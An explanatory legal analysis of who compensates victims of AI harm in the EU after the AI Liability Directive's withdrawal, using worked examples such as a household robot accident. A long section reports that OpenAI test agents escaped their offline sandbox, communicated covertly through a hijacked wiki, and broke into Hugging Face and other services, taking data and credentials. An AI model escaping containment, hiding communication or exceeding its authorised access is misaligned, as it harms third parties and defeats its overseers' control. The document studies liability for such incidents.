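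Hungary, which was then chairing the Council's meetings, tried to answer many of these complaints in the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). Its draft of Article 4 removed the lists of AI Act duties, the distinction between high-risk and other systems, and the exception for claimants with enough evidence. If the accountant proved the software firm's fault, the court would have presumed that the fault had affected her score, but she would still have had to prove that the score caused her loss.

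Hungary's draft was much easier to follow, but it dropped the requirement that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system. A firm that had merely forgotten to register its software might have had to prove that this made no difference to her score, though it could usually have done so easily. Italy had accepted the presumption only on condition that it did not become disguised strict liability, and the change moved it a little closer to that.

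## What can a victim of AI harm claim under the law that remains?

Kokalari's view that the EU already has a full rulebook is most accurate when an AI product injures someone or damages their belongings. The main law for such cases is the new Product Liability Directive, which requires the manufacturer to pay even if it was careful. The AI Act, on which Kokalari relied, does not provide compensation. For financial losses or damage to a business, most victims depend on national law, where they usually have to prove fault without the help that the withdrawn directive would have offered.

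Suppose that in January 2027 a self-employed translator buys a household robot for €1,500, straight from the factory. It tidies her flat, and she connects it to her laptop so that it can manage her calendar. One night in March the manufacturer installs a software update. The next morning the robot reaches for a box on top of a bookcase and pulls the bookcase over. The fall breaks her arm, the bookcase, a glass table and a scanner. She shouts at the robot to clear everything up, and it deletes every file on her laptop.

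### Whom she can sue

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Lawyers used to disagree over whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The directive also treats a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. The translator could therefore claim for her deleted photos even if she had bought only an app. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a robot is responsible for it.

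Information is not a product, which could limit claims over chatbot advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a chatbot that gives similar advice could rely on this ruling. The victim could reply that a chatbot is software and produced the advice by running. The victim's argument seems stronger, because the new directive is meant to cover damage that software causes "through its execution", but courts have not yet decided the point.

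The translator can sue the robot's manufacturer, or a company that put its own brand on a robot somebody else made. If a defective component caused the accident, such as a language model from another developer, she can also sue the maker of that component. She can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. This largely spares her from having to find out which company made the mistake.

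A manufacturer outside the EU may be hard to sue from Europe, so the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim from the firm that stores and ships the product. The shop is liable only if no such company in the EU can be found and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same can apply to an online marketplace if an ordinary customer would take it for the seller.

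No clause in the robot's terms of use can take these rights away from her, but companies can use contracts to shift liability between themselves. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office and wrote CEPA's article in a personal capacity, warns that American and Chinese developers will use waivers to pass their risk to European customers. A start-up that adapts a model might have to accept all liability for the result. The directive would still let an injured person sue the developer of a defective model, but it leaves most disputes between the developer and the start-up to their contract and national law.

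### When an AI product is defective

The translator has to show that the robot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. A court would consider how people can be expected to use the robot, including foreseeable misuse, and whether it met safety and cybersecurity rules. A warning in the manual that the robot may pull down furniture would not make it safe. The release of a better robot in April would not by itself prove that hers was defective.

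The court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The robot's maker could not escape liability just by showing that the accident was unforeseeable, though it might in a claim based on fault.

A kettle manufacturer is mostly responsible for the state of the kettle when it leaves the factory, but a software company can change its product years later. The new directive therefore keeps the manufacturer liable for software under its control, including the March update. The manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply a security update that the robot needs to stay safe. It cannot reduce the compensation it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the weakness. If the company did supply the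 update and the owner neglected to install it, a court may reduce her compensation.

It is harder to say whether an AI system is defective when it makes only occasional mistakes. Suppose a program that reads scans misses 2% of tumours, while radiologists miss 4%. A court might decide that the program was as safe as anyone could expect, and a patient whose tumour it missed would then get no compensation under strict liability. The directive sets no acceptable error rate and does not settle whether to compare the program with a doctor or with a better program.

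### How she can prove it

The translator must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has sued and presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The withdrawn directive would have allowed this only for high-risk AI, but the new Product Liability Directive allows it for every product. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, and even to compile new documents. This is a large change for some countries. The Belgian government has acknowledged that it goes further than Belgium's existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national plans.

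The right applies only against a defendant in a lawsuit for compensation, so national law still decides whether she can see any evidence before suing. The manufacturer can also ask her for evidence, such as the exact instructions she gave the robot.

A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
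- The translator shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes, and a robot that pulls a bookcase onto its owner comes fairly close.

If the robot is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that one caused the other.

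A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the translator would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because the technology is so complex. She then has to show only that the point she cannot prove is likely. She has to argue that proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty. The recitals mention machine learning, and cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

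This addresses opacity better than anything in the AI Act, and it is an exaggeration to say that victims have no help with AI evidence. However, the manufacturer can rebut every presumption, and showing that a defect is "likely" may still require an expert whose fee exceeds the value of a small claim, such as one for a glass table.

### The defect nobody could have found

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of several defences. It can show that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which matters for accidents during testing, or that complying with the law caused the defect. It can also show that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but the robot's maker could not rely on this defence because it controlled the update.

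The most important defence in AI cases may be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The manufacturer would have to show that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to discover it, so it could not rely on its own engineers' ignorance. If it still controls the product after the sale, it probably also has to consider what became known later.

A developer could argue that no existing test can reveal everything a trained model might do, so the robot's behaviour that morning was undiscoverable. If courts accepted this defence, AI companies would regain much of the protection they lose under strict liability. The translator could answer that the real defect was the robot's tendency to act unpredictably while strong enough to move furniture, and that the maker knew about this. Her reading fits the recital on unexpected behaviour better. But recitals only guide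 how courts interpret a law's articles and can't override them, so the developer's argument could still succeed.

Countries may also drop the defence, within limits. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A victim of the same robot accident could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

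A victim normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after for an injury that is slow to appear.

### What the translator gets back

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The sums below are illustrative and assume that the translator proves her case.

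| Loss | Amount | Can she recover it under the new directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment that her insurance does not cover | €800 | Yes |
| Six weeks' earnings lost because of the broken arm | €4,500 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €3,000 | If national law compensates it |
| Glass table | €500 | Yes |
| Bookcase for novels and work dictionaries | €400 | Yes, because its use was partly private |
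| Scanner used only for work | €600 | No |
| Recovery of family photos | €700 | Yes |
| Recovery of clients' files | €1,000 | No |
| Contract lost because the clients' files were missing | €2,500 | No |
| The robot | €1,500 | No |

Her losses total €15,500. The manufacturer would owe her €6,900, or €9,900 if national law allows the full sum for pain and suffering. Januschewsky notes that the old law also made victims bear the first €500 of property damage. That would have cut her €900 for the table and the bookcase by more than half.

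Some of the distinctions are odd. She can recover the €4,500 in business income because she lost it through an injury, but not the income from the lost contract, because that loss followed from the loss of work files. Property that she uses both privately and for work is covered, but data that she uses for both is not, so she gets nothing for a file that contains the addresses of both friends and clients. The directive's recitals justify the rule on data by the risk of too many lawsuits, which is a reason for some limit but hardly for this one. She would also get nothing for photos that she could restore from a free backup.

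Under consumer sales law, she could ask the shop to repair or replace the robot or, failing that, to refund her. Whether she can recover the remaining €4,100, for the scanner, the clients' files and the contract, depends on national law. If a translation agency had owned everything in the room, it could have claimed none of its losses under the directive, though an employee with a broken arm could still have claimed for her injury.

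The withdrawn directive would have applied to the €4,100 to the extent that national law compensates such losses, but it would have helped her only modestly. Assuming the robot was not a high-risk system, she would have had to prove the manufacturer's fault without disclosure under Article 3, and then persuade the court that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. Under the remaining law, she might do nearly as well by bringing both claims in one lawsuit and using the evidence she obtains about the defect to show fault.

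Purely financial loss is a larger gap, because AI agents increasingly handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses from its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses that person's savings. Victims also cannot claim under the directive for discrimination or breaches of privacy.

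### When the new rules start, and where

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

Which rules apply depends on when the manufacturer placed the translator's robot on the market, meaning when it first supplied that particular robot for distribution or use in the EU. If the robot had been in the shop's stockroom since November 2026, the old rules would have applied, even though she bought it in January. The old rules also apply to an AI system that a company released earlier, unless a later update or the system's own learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. A routine security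 patch would not be enough, but developers replace their AI models so often that the number of systems under the old rules should fall quickly.

Many governments are late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's survey found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, completing the process there, according to Januschewsky. At least four countries have therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

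The delay matters because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If the translator lived in a country without a new law, the judge would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed. If the wording did not allow it, she might have to seek compensation for her broken arm by suing her own government for failing to act, which is slow.

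### The AI Act punishes companies but does not pay victims

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson told journalists in September 2026 that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards against dangerous AI. A month later, according to Jahangir, Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Both were discussing prevention. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the most capable models, has been able to fine companies and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Whether those powers are sufficient is a separate question from who pays when prevention fails.

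The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Benifei objects that victims would get none of the money from fines.

The text of the Act supports Benifei's point. The GDPR provides for fines and also entitles anyone harmed by a breach of its rules to compensation. The AI Act, written a few years later, provides for fines but includes no such right to compensation. Benifei still sees a use for fines, and told Soares that Europe needed them, along with enforcement, to discourage irresponsible companies.

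The Act can still help victims indirectly, through the new Product Liability Directive. If a medical device fails to meet one of the Act's safety requirements and injures a patient, she can cite the breach, and the court should presume that the device was defective. She could do the same if the device failed to keep the logs the Act requires. The two laws work together quite well here, but only once the relevant parts of the Act apply.

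The AI omnibus postponed many of those parts. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament finally approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Act's existing bans and its rules for general-purpose models remain in force.

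A patient injured by an AI device in 2027 can sue under the new Product Liability Directive, but she cannot rely on a breach of AI Act duties that do not yet apply to the device. She would have to use other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, or one of the other presumptions. The omnibus also leaves the rejected accountant with one fewer way to show fault, because until December 2027 the software firm has no duty under the Act to examine its training data for bias.

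### What national law adds

The new directive leaves national claims based on contract or fault intact. These claims can cover business losses and can be brought against deployers, such as a hospital or shop that carelessly uses an AI system made by someone else. What a victim can recover differs considerably between countries, for example between France and Germany.

If an excavator steered by AI cuts a power cable because the building firm ignored the instructions, a nearby café might lose €2,000 in takings while it is closed and €300 worth of food that spoils in its freezer. Under the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and the code makes no general exception for lost money. The café can claim all €2,300 if it proves the firm's fault and a sufficiently direct link to its losses. The German Civil Code protects a list of interests, including health and property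 but not money as such. The café can normally claim for the food, which was its property, but not for the takings, because the cable belonged to somebody else. To recover the takings, it would need another ground, such as a contract or the breach of a law meant to protect it.

France and Germany also differ on whether a victim must prove fault. Suppose the translator's robot had knocked over a visiting friend instead. In France, a person who has custody of a thing is generally liable for the harm it does, even if they were careful, so the friend could claim from the translator without proving a mistake. But a court would have to decide whether the translator still controlled a robot that moved autonomously. In Germany, the friend would normally have to prove that the translator had been careless. In either country, the friend could claim from the manufacturer if the robot was defective.

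National courts can help victims without waiting for a new law. In 1968 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a farmer's claim against a vaccine manufacturer. Thousands of his chickens had died of the disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent. The court held that once the farmer had proved that the vaccine was defective and had killed his birds, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. The translator could use the same rule in Germany to claim for her scanner.

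This supports those who think the withdrawn directive was unnecessary. Van der Putten argued in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* that existing rules could resolve some of the lawsuits it would have encouraged, and that others would probably have failed anyway. But the farmer still had to prove the defect and the cause of death. Botero Arcila observes in *AI Liability in Europe* (2023) that such points can be difficult or too expensive to prove with AI. Fault law has no general equivalent of the new directive's presumption for complex technology.

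Benifei told Euronews in March 2025 that a liability directive could create "a common minimum standard". The withdrawn text would have set one only for rules on proof, so the café would still have recovered its lost takings in France but not in Germany.

The table sets out the main claim for each kind of harm from an AI system.

| Harm | Main law that covers it | Must the victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
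| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product | New Product Liability Directive | No |
| Damage to property with at least some private use | New Product Liability Directive | No |
| Loss of purely private data | New Product Liability Directive | No |
| Injury or damage from a product placed on the market before 9 December 2026 | National law based on the 1985 directive, if the product falls within it | No |
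| A defect in the product itself | Sales law, against the seller | No |
| Damage to work-only property, or loss of work data | Contract or national fault law | Usually, though some courts make the manufacturer disprove it |
| A company's losses | Contract or national fault law | Usually |
| An individual's purely financial loss | Contract, or national fault law where it covers such losses | Usually |
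| Discrimination by an employer | EU and national discrimination law | No, and the employer must disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it |
| Discrimination caused by a software supplier | National fault law in most cases | Usually |
| Misuse or leak of personal data | GDPR | No, but she must prove a breach of the GDPR and damage |
| Harm from a deployer's careless use of AI | National fault law | Usually, but not under France's rule on things in a person's custody |
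| Breach of the AI Act that harms nobody | AI Act, through fines | No compensation is due |

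## Who pays when an AI agent causes damage while it is being tested?

EU product liability law mainly concerns products that companies have already released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Jahangir reports that such incidents intensified the European debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. They also gave supporters of a liability law a better answer to the Liberal MEP who had said in early 2025 that stakeholders knew of no case that fell outside existing law.

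### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tested how well its models could hack by giving 898 exercises to agents that had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. It intended the agents to work without internet access, but they found ways to get online and exchange messages. Most of the exercises they discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

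Starting on 10 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data stored on Hugging Face into a public dataset. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and it did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and refused to take part, while others carried on.

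Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) said in an updated statement that the agents had also got into accounts on four other online services.

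By September, Anthropic had disclosed four similar accidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models therefore did not need to escape. This could matter in court, because a wrong setting is easier to prove than a failure to foresee an escape.

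### Who has paid so far

Hugging Face and OpenAI seem mostly to have borne their own costs. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, using an open Chinese model on its own computers, according to TechSpot. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that the industry could study.

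The $100mn request was not a claim for damages, and the sum was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, although The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* described it as an invoice. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by late July, but it gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence. Delangue has not sued.

OpenAI itself paused some training for two weeks, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for its investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. New security controls will increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%, although OpenAI said they were not a direct reaction to this one incident.

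The accident was expensive for OpenAI, which caused it, even without a court case. But OpenAI spent most of the money on fixing its own systems, which does not repair a victim's systems. Delangue could meet OpenAI's executives and put public pressure on them, but a company with twelve employees would have much less influence and would depend more on the law.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

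Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's omnibus kept the exemption. The exemption lets engineers test a prototype without first meeting the duties for a finished product. OpenAI's research model was a prototype and the test was internal, so on a plain reading the Act did not apply to it.

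The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An example is letting recruitment software score real applicants for a month. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack real companies, so the break-in probably does not count as such testing. Oddly, a developer whose agents reach the public by accident may therefore avoid rules that apply to a carefully planned public trial.

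The exemption also ends once a company has released a model. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore has duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model drove the main attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced part of it, and it was these agents that copied private data into a public dataset. It is much easier to argue that the Act applies to this smaller part of the incident.

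The Commission could try to apply Article 55 to the unreleased model. That article sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks that come from a model's "development". A company with a powerful model on the European market might therefore also have to manage risks that arise in its laboratory. Küsters reads the law more narrowly in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that the duties to report incidents and maintain cybersecurity apply only to models that a company has placed on the market, so the break-in probably falls outside them. No court has ruled on the question.

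OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company may report an incident out of caution without accepting that the law requires it. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the wiki report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as required by Article 55.

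### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The office first used them on 24 August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

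The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

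Virkkunen, who considers the AI Act sufficient for autonomous agents, presented the requests as evidence that the Commission is enforcing it. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so its case would qualify under the official's interpretation.

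Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's wording favours him, because it defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use for its intended purpose. The Commission has a better argument from the exemption's purpose. Lawmakers wanted to protect laboratory experiments and had little apparent reason to exempt damage outside the laboratory. EU courts consider a law's purpose, so the Commission could still win.

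Other critics accept that the Act applies but say the Commission is too timid in using it. Uuk told Jahangir that Voss has said enforcement is weaker than he would like and that companies do too little to avoid losing control of their models. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit organisations, two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. According to Uuk, the signatories also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves.

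A win for the Commission would not compensate Hugging Face, but it could help other victims, because national courts often treat breaking a legal duty as evidence of fault. If the testing exemption applies, victims lose that evidence too.

### Why product liability law does not help

Only natural persons can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it even if the agents had destroyed every file on its servers. The incident also happened months before the directive's rules begin to apply.

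Suppose that in March 2027 an agent escapes from a test and deletes a retired teacher's family photos from an online storage service. If the agent were a finished product, she could claim the recovery costs from its developer. Here, however, the developer could use the directive's defence for products that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. The teacher could argue that the escape put the agent into service, but she would face much the same objection that Scannell makes under the AI Act.

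If strict liability starts only when a product is sold, the developer is strictly liable for the version it thought safe enough to sell, but not for the version it was still testing. This made sense for products such as kettles, because a faulty prototype normally stays in the factory and can hurt only the people who work there. But an AI agent with an internet connection can cause damage anywhere before its developer starts selling it.

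The teacher might do better by suing the storage service. If weak security made its app defective, the service would owe her the full amount even though the intruder contributed to the damage. This is reasonable protection for her, but the law could make the hacked company pay first, rather than the company that lost control of the agent. The storage service would then have to recover the money from the developer, usually by proving fault.

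### What a negligence claim would require

A European company would have to rely mainly on national fault law to seek compensation. Suppose the agents had exposed a private dataset belonging to a translation start-up in Lyon. The start-up pays an investigator €8,000 to find out what happened and loses a €30,000 contract because its client no longer trusts it.

French fault law would apply to a claim for damage caused by an AI agent during testing, and German law requires people who create a danger to take reasonable precautions. These principles are settled, but it is much less clear what precautions a company must take when it tests hacking agents, because hardly any court has considered the question.

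The start-up would find useful evidence in OpenAI's own account:

- An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how important this was. OpenAI then resumed the tests.
- The company had systems that monitor the reasoning its models write down, but it did not run them on these tests.
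- When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of up to more than 100.

OpenAI could reply that it had checked the isolated environment beforehand and that the agents escaped through weaknesses nobody knew about. It could also say that the test was supposed to measure what the models could do without their usual safeguards, so those had to be off. This is a fair reason for weaker safeguards inside the test, but not for the lack of monitoring, since watching the agents would not have made them worse at hacking.

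OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the start-up could not rely on this statement alone to prove that better precautions would have prevented the damage. It would have to show that the monitoring available in early July would have been good enough, and it might need an expert to do so.

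A claim over a second escape would be easier, because any laboratory whose agents escape in 2027 will find it hard to persuade a judge that it had no warning. In July, OpenAI called the first incident "unprecedented", which helps it argue that it could not have foreseen what happened. But it also said that it expected such incidents to become more common, and it later described this one as a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

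If the start-up proved fault, it would be in a similar position to the café that lost its takings. It could probably recover the full €38,000 in France, but in Germany it might need another legal basis, such as a law on trade secrets. Germany's computer crime laws would be hard to use because they generally require intent. Some agents reasoned about whether their actions were authorised, but an agent has no legal personality, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

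The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added little in the Hugging Face case. Its disclosure rules would not have applied, because testing how well a model can hack is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. Its presumption of a causal link might have applied, but the link is unusually clear here because the agents left thousands of records. The case is therefore a better argument for a new law than for reviving the old text. OpenAI helped most with the evidence by choosing to publish a detailed report. Another developer might publish nothing, and the directive would not have given the start-up a right to that developer's records.

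### Suing an American developer from Europe

EU rules determine which country's courts can hear a claim against a defendant based in the EU. For most claims against a company based elsewhere, each country applies its own rules. French and German courts generally accept claims over damage that occurred in their country, and France also lets a French company sue a foreign one in French courts in most cases. The start-up could therefore probably sue OpenAI in France, and EU rules would normally require the court to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred.

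It can be harder to say where damage to data occurs. The start-up is in Lyon, but its dataset may have been on servers in Virginia. If a court decided that the damage occurred there, American law could apply, and any help the EU had given claimants under its members' laws might not. A court could equally decide that a company suffers the damage where it runs its business. This point is disputed, and it matters more for data than for physical injuries.

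The start-up might also struggle to collect the money after winning a judgment. No treaty makes American courts enforce French judgments automatically, so it would have to ask a court in a state such as California to enforce the judgment, or find OpenAI assets in Europe. A developer that earns billions from European customers has good reason to pay, but a small foreign laboratory with no business in the EU might ignore the judgment.

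The law is no clearer in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the case has no merit. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026). The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness, so his doubt should not discourage victims who only want compensation.

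### Proposals to make developers pay

Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, and other MEPs also see a gap in the law there. Uuk told Jahangir that Van Sparrentak, Benifei and Voss had all spoken publicly about incidents that showed that the law does not fully protect European citizens and businesses when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

The simplest way to close part of this gap would be to remove the Product Liability Directive's defence for unreleased products when an AI agent escapes. The teacher could then claim for her photos without proving fault. But this would not help Hugging Face or the start-up in Lyon, because companies still could not claim. To help them, an act would have to cover business losses as well as testing, a much larger change than reviving the withdrawn directive.

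Altman's framework, which Stanciuc describes based on a Politico report, is narrower. It would depend on whether a company's models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This criterion suits harm during testing because a model can be dangerous before its release. The framework would not help a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects or the owner of a household robot.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A framework that at first covers only a few rich laboratories could then apply to small developers, including some that publish their models for anyone to download and cannot control what others do with them.

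Stanciuc does not report whether Altman wants liability without fault. Under that rule, Hugging Face would need to prove only its losses and that OpenAI's agents caused them. If a victim still had to prove carelessness, OpenAI could defend itself much as it can now.

Altman's company, OpenAI, has an interest in how governments respond to the hack. In August it called for California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had lobbied against a year earlier. Fortune suggested that this could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supports safe AI after the hack. The company's interest is a reason to wait for the details of the liability proposal before treating it as a concession, though it does not make the proposal a bad one.

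Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, draws on a doctrine that American courts already use. Under it, a company that blasts rock with dynamite usually has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution, because no amount of care makes blasting safe. Porcaro argues that advanced AI likewise creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can remove completely. The doctrine would suit testing because it applies to dangerous activities whether or not anyone has sold a product.

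If developers have to pay for every accident during a test, they might run fewer tests, even though testing makes AI safer, and learn about a model's dangers only after releasing it. This risk is real if the law is strict about tests and lenient about released products. It is much smaller if developers are liable in both cases, because skipping a test would then only postpone the accident and probably make it more expensive.

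All of these proposals work only if the victim knows whom to sue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible, and a less capable victim might never have noticed it. Independent experts who advise the Commission have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Küsters wants the Commission to specify how developers must report serious accidents during tests, and points out that aviation investigators examine crashes on test flights as well as commercial ones. Such a duty would not make anyone pay for the damage, but without it the start-up in Lyon might have a good claim and not know which company to sue.

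## What would stronger liability rules do for victims and for AI companies?

The AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. The EU could go further and make companies pay without proof of fault, with or without compulsory insurance and limits on compensation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the directive, describes a hypothetical accident that helps compare these options. A company operates cleaning robots throughout a city, and one employee supervises them remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, drives into it and injures the baby.

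The robot's vision software may have misread the scene, its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee may have looked away, or someone may have sabotaged the sensors. Suppose the injury costs €90,000 and the cleaning company has nine employees.

### Who would pay for the baby's injury

Under the new Product Liability Directive, the parents can claim from the manufacturer if the robot was defective. They can normally claim from the cleaning company only if they prove that the company was careless, and the withdrawn directive would have kept that requirement.

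A reversed burden of proof would help victims more. The cleaning company would have to pay unless it proved it had been careful, so it would need good records of its updates and supervision. Fernandez (2023), writing for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed this rule for most high-risk systems and strict liability for general-purpose AI. The Commission left a reversed burden out of its options, partly because 63% of the businesses in its public consultation opposed it.

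With strict liability, the parents would only have to prove that the robot injured their baby. The European Commission considered this for professional operators of AI that could seriously harm the public, such as drones and autonomous vehicles. It also considered making these operators buy insurance and letting victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurer would pay for the baby's treatment and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or software supplier. Someone might still have to find out why the robot failed to detect the stroller, but the parents would not have to wait for the answer.

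For the small cleaning company, strict liability with insurance replaces the risk of a large bill with a yearly premium. But it has to pay the premium even if it never makes a mistake. If insurance is compulsory and no insurer will cover its robots, it can't operate them.

### Parliament's 2020 resolution and its caps

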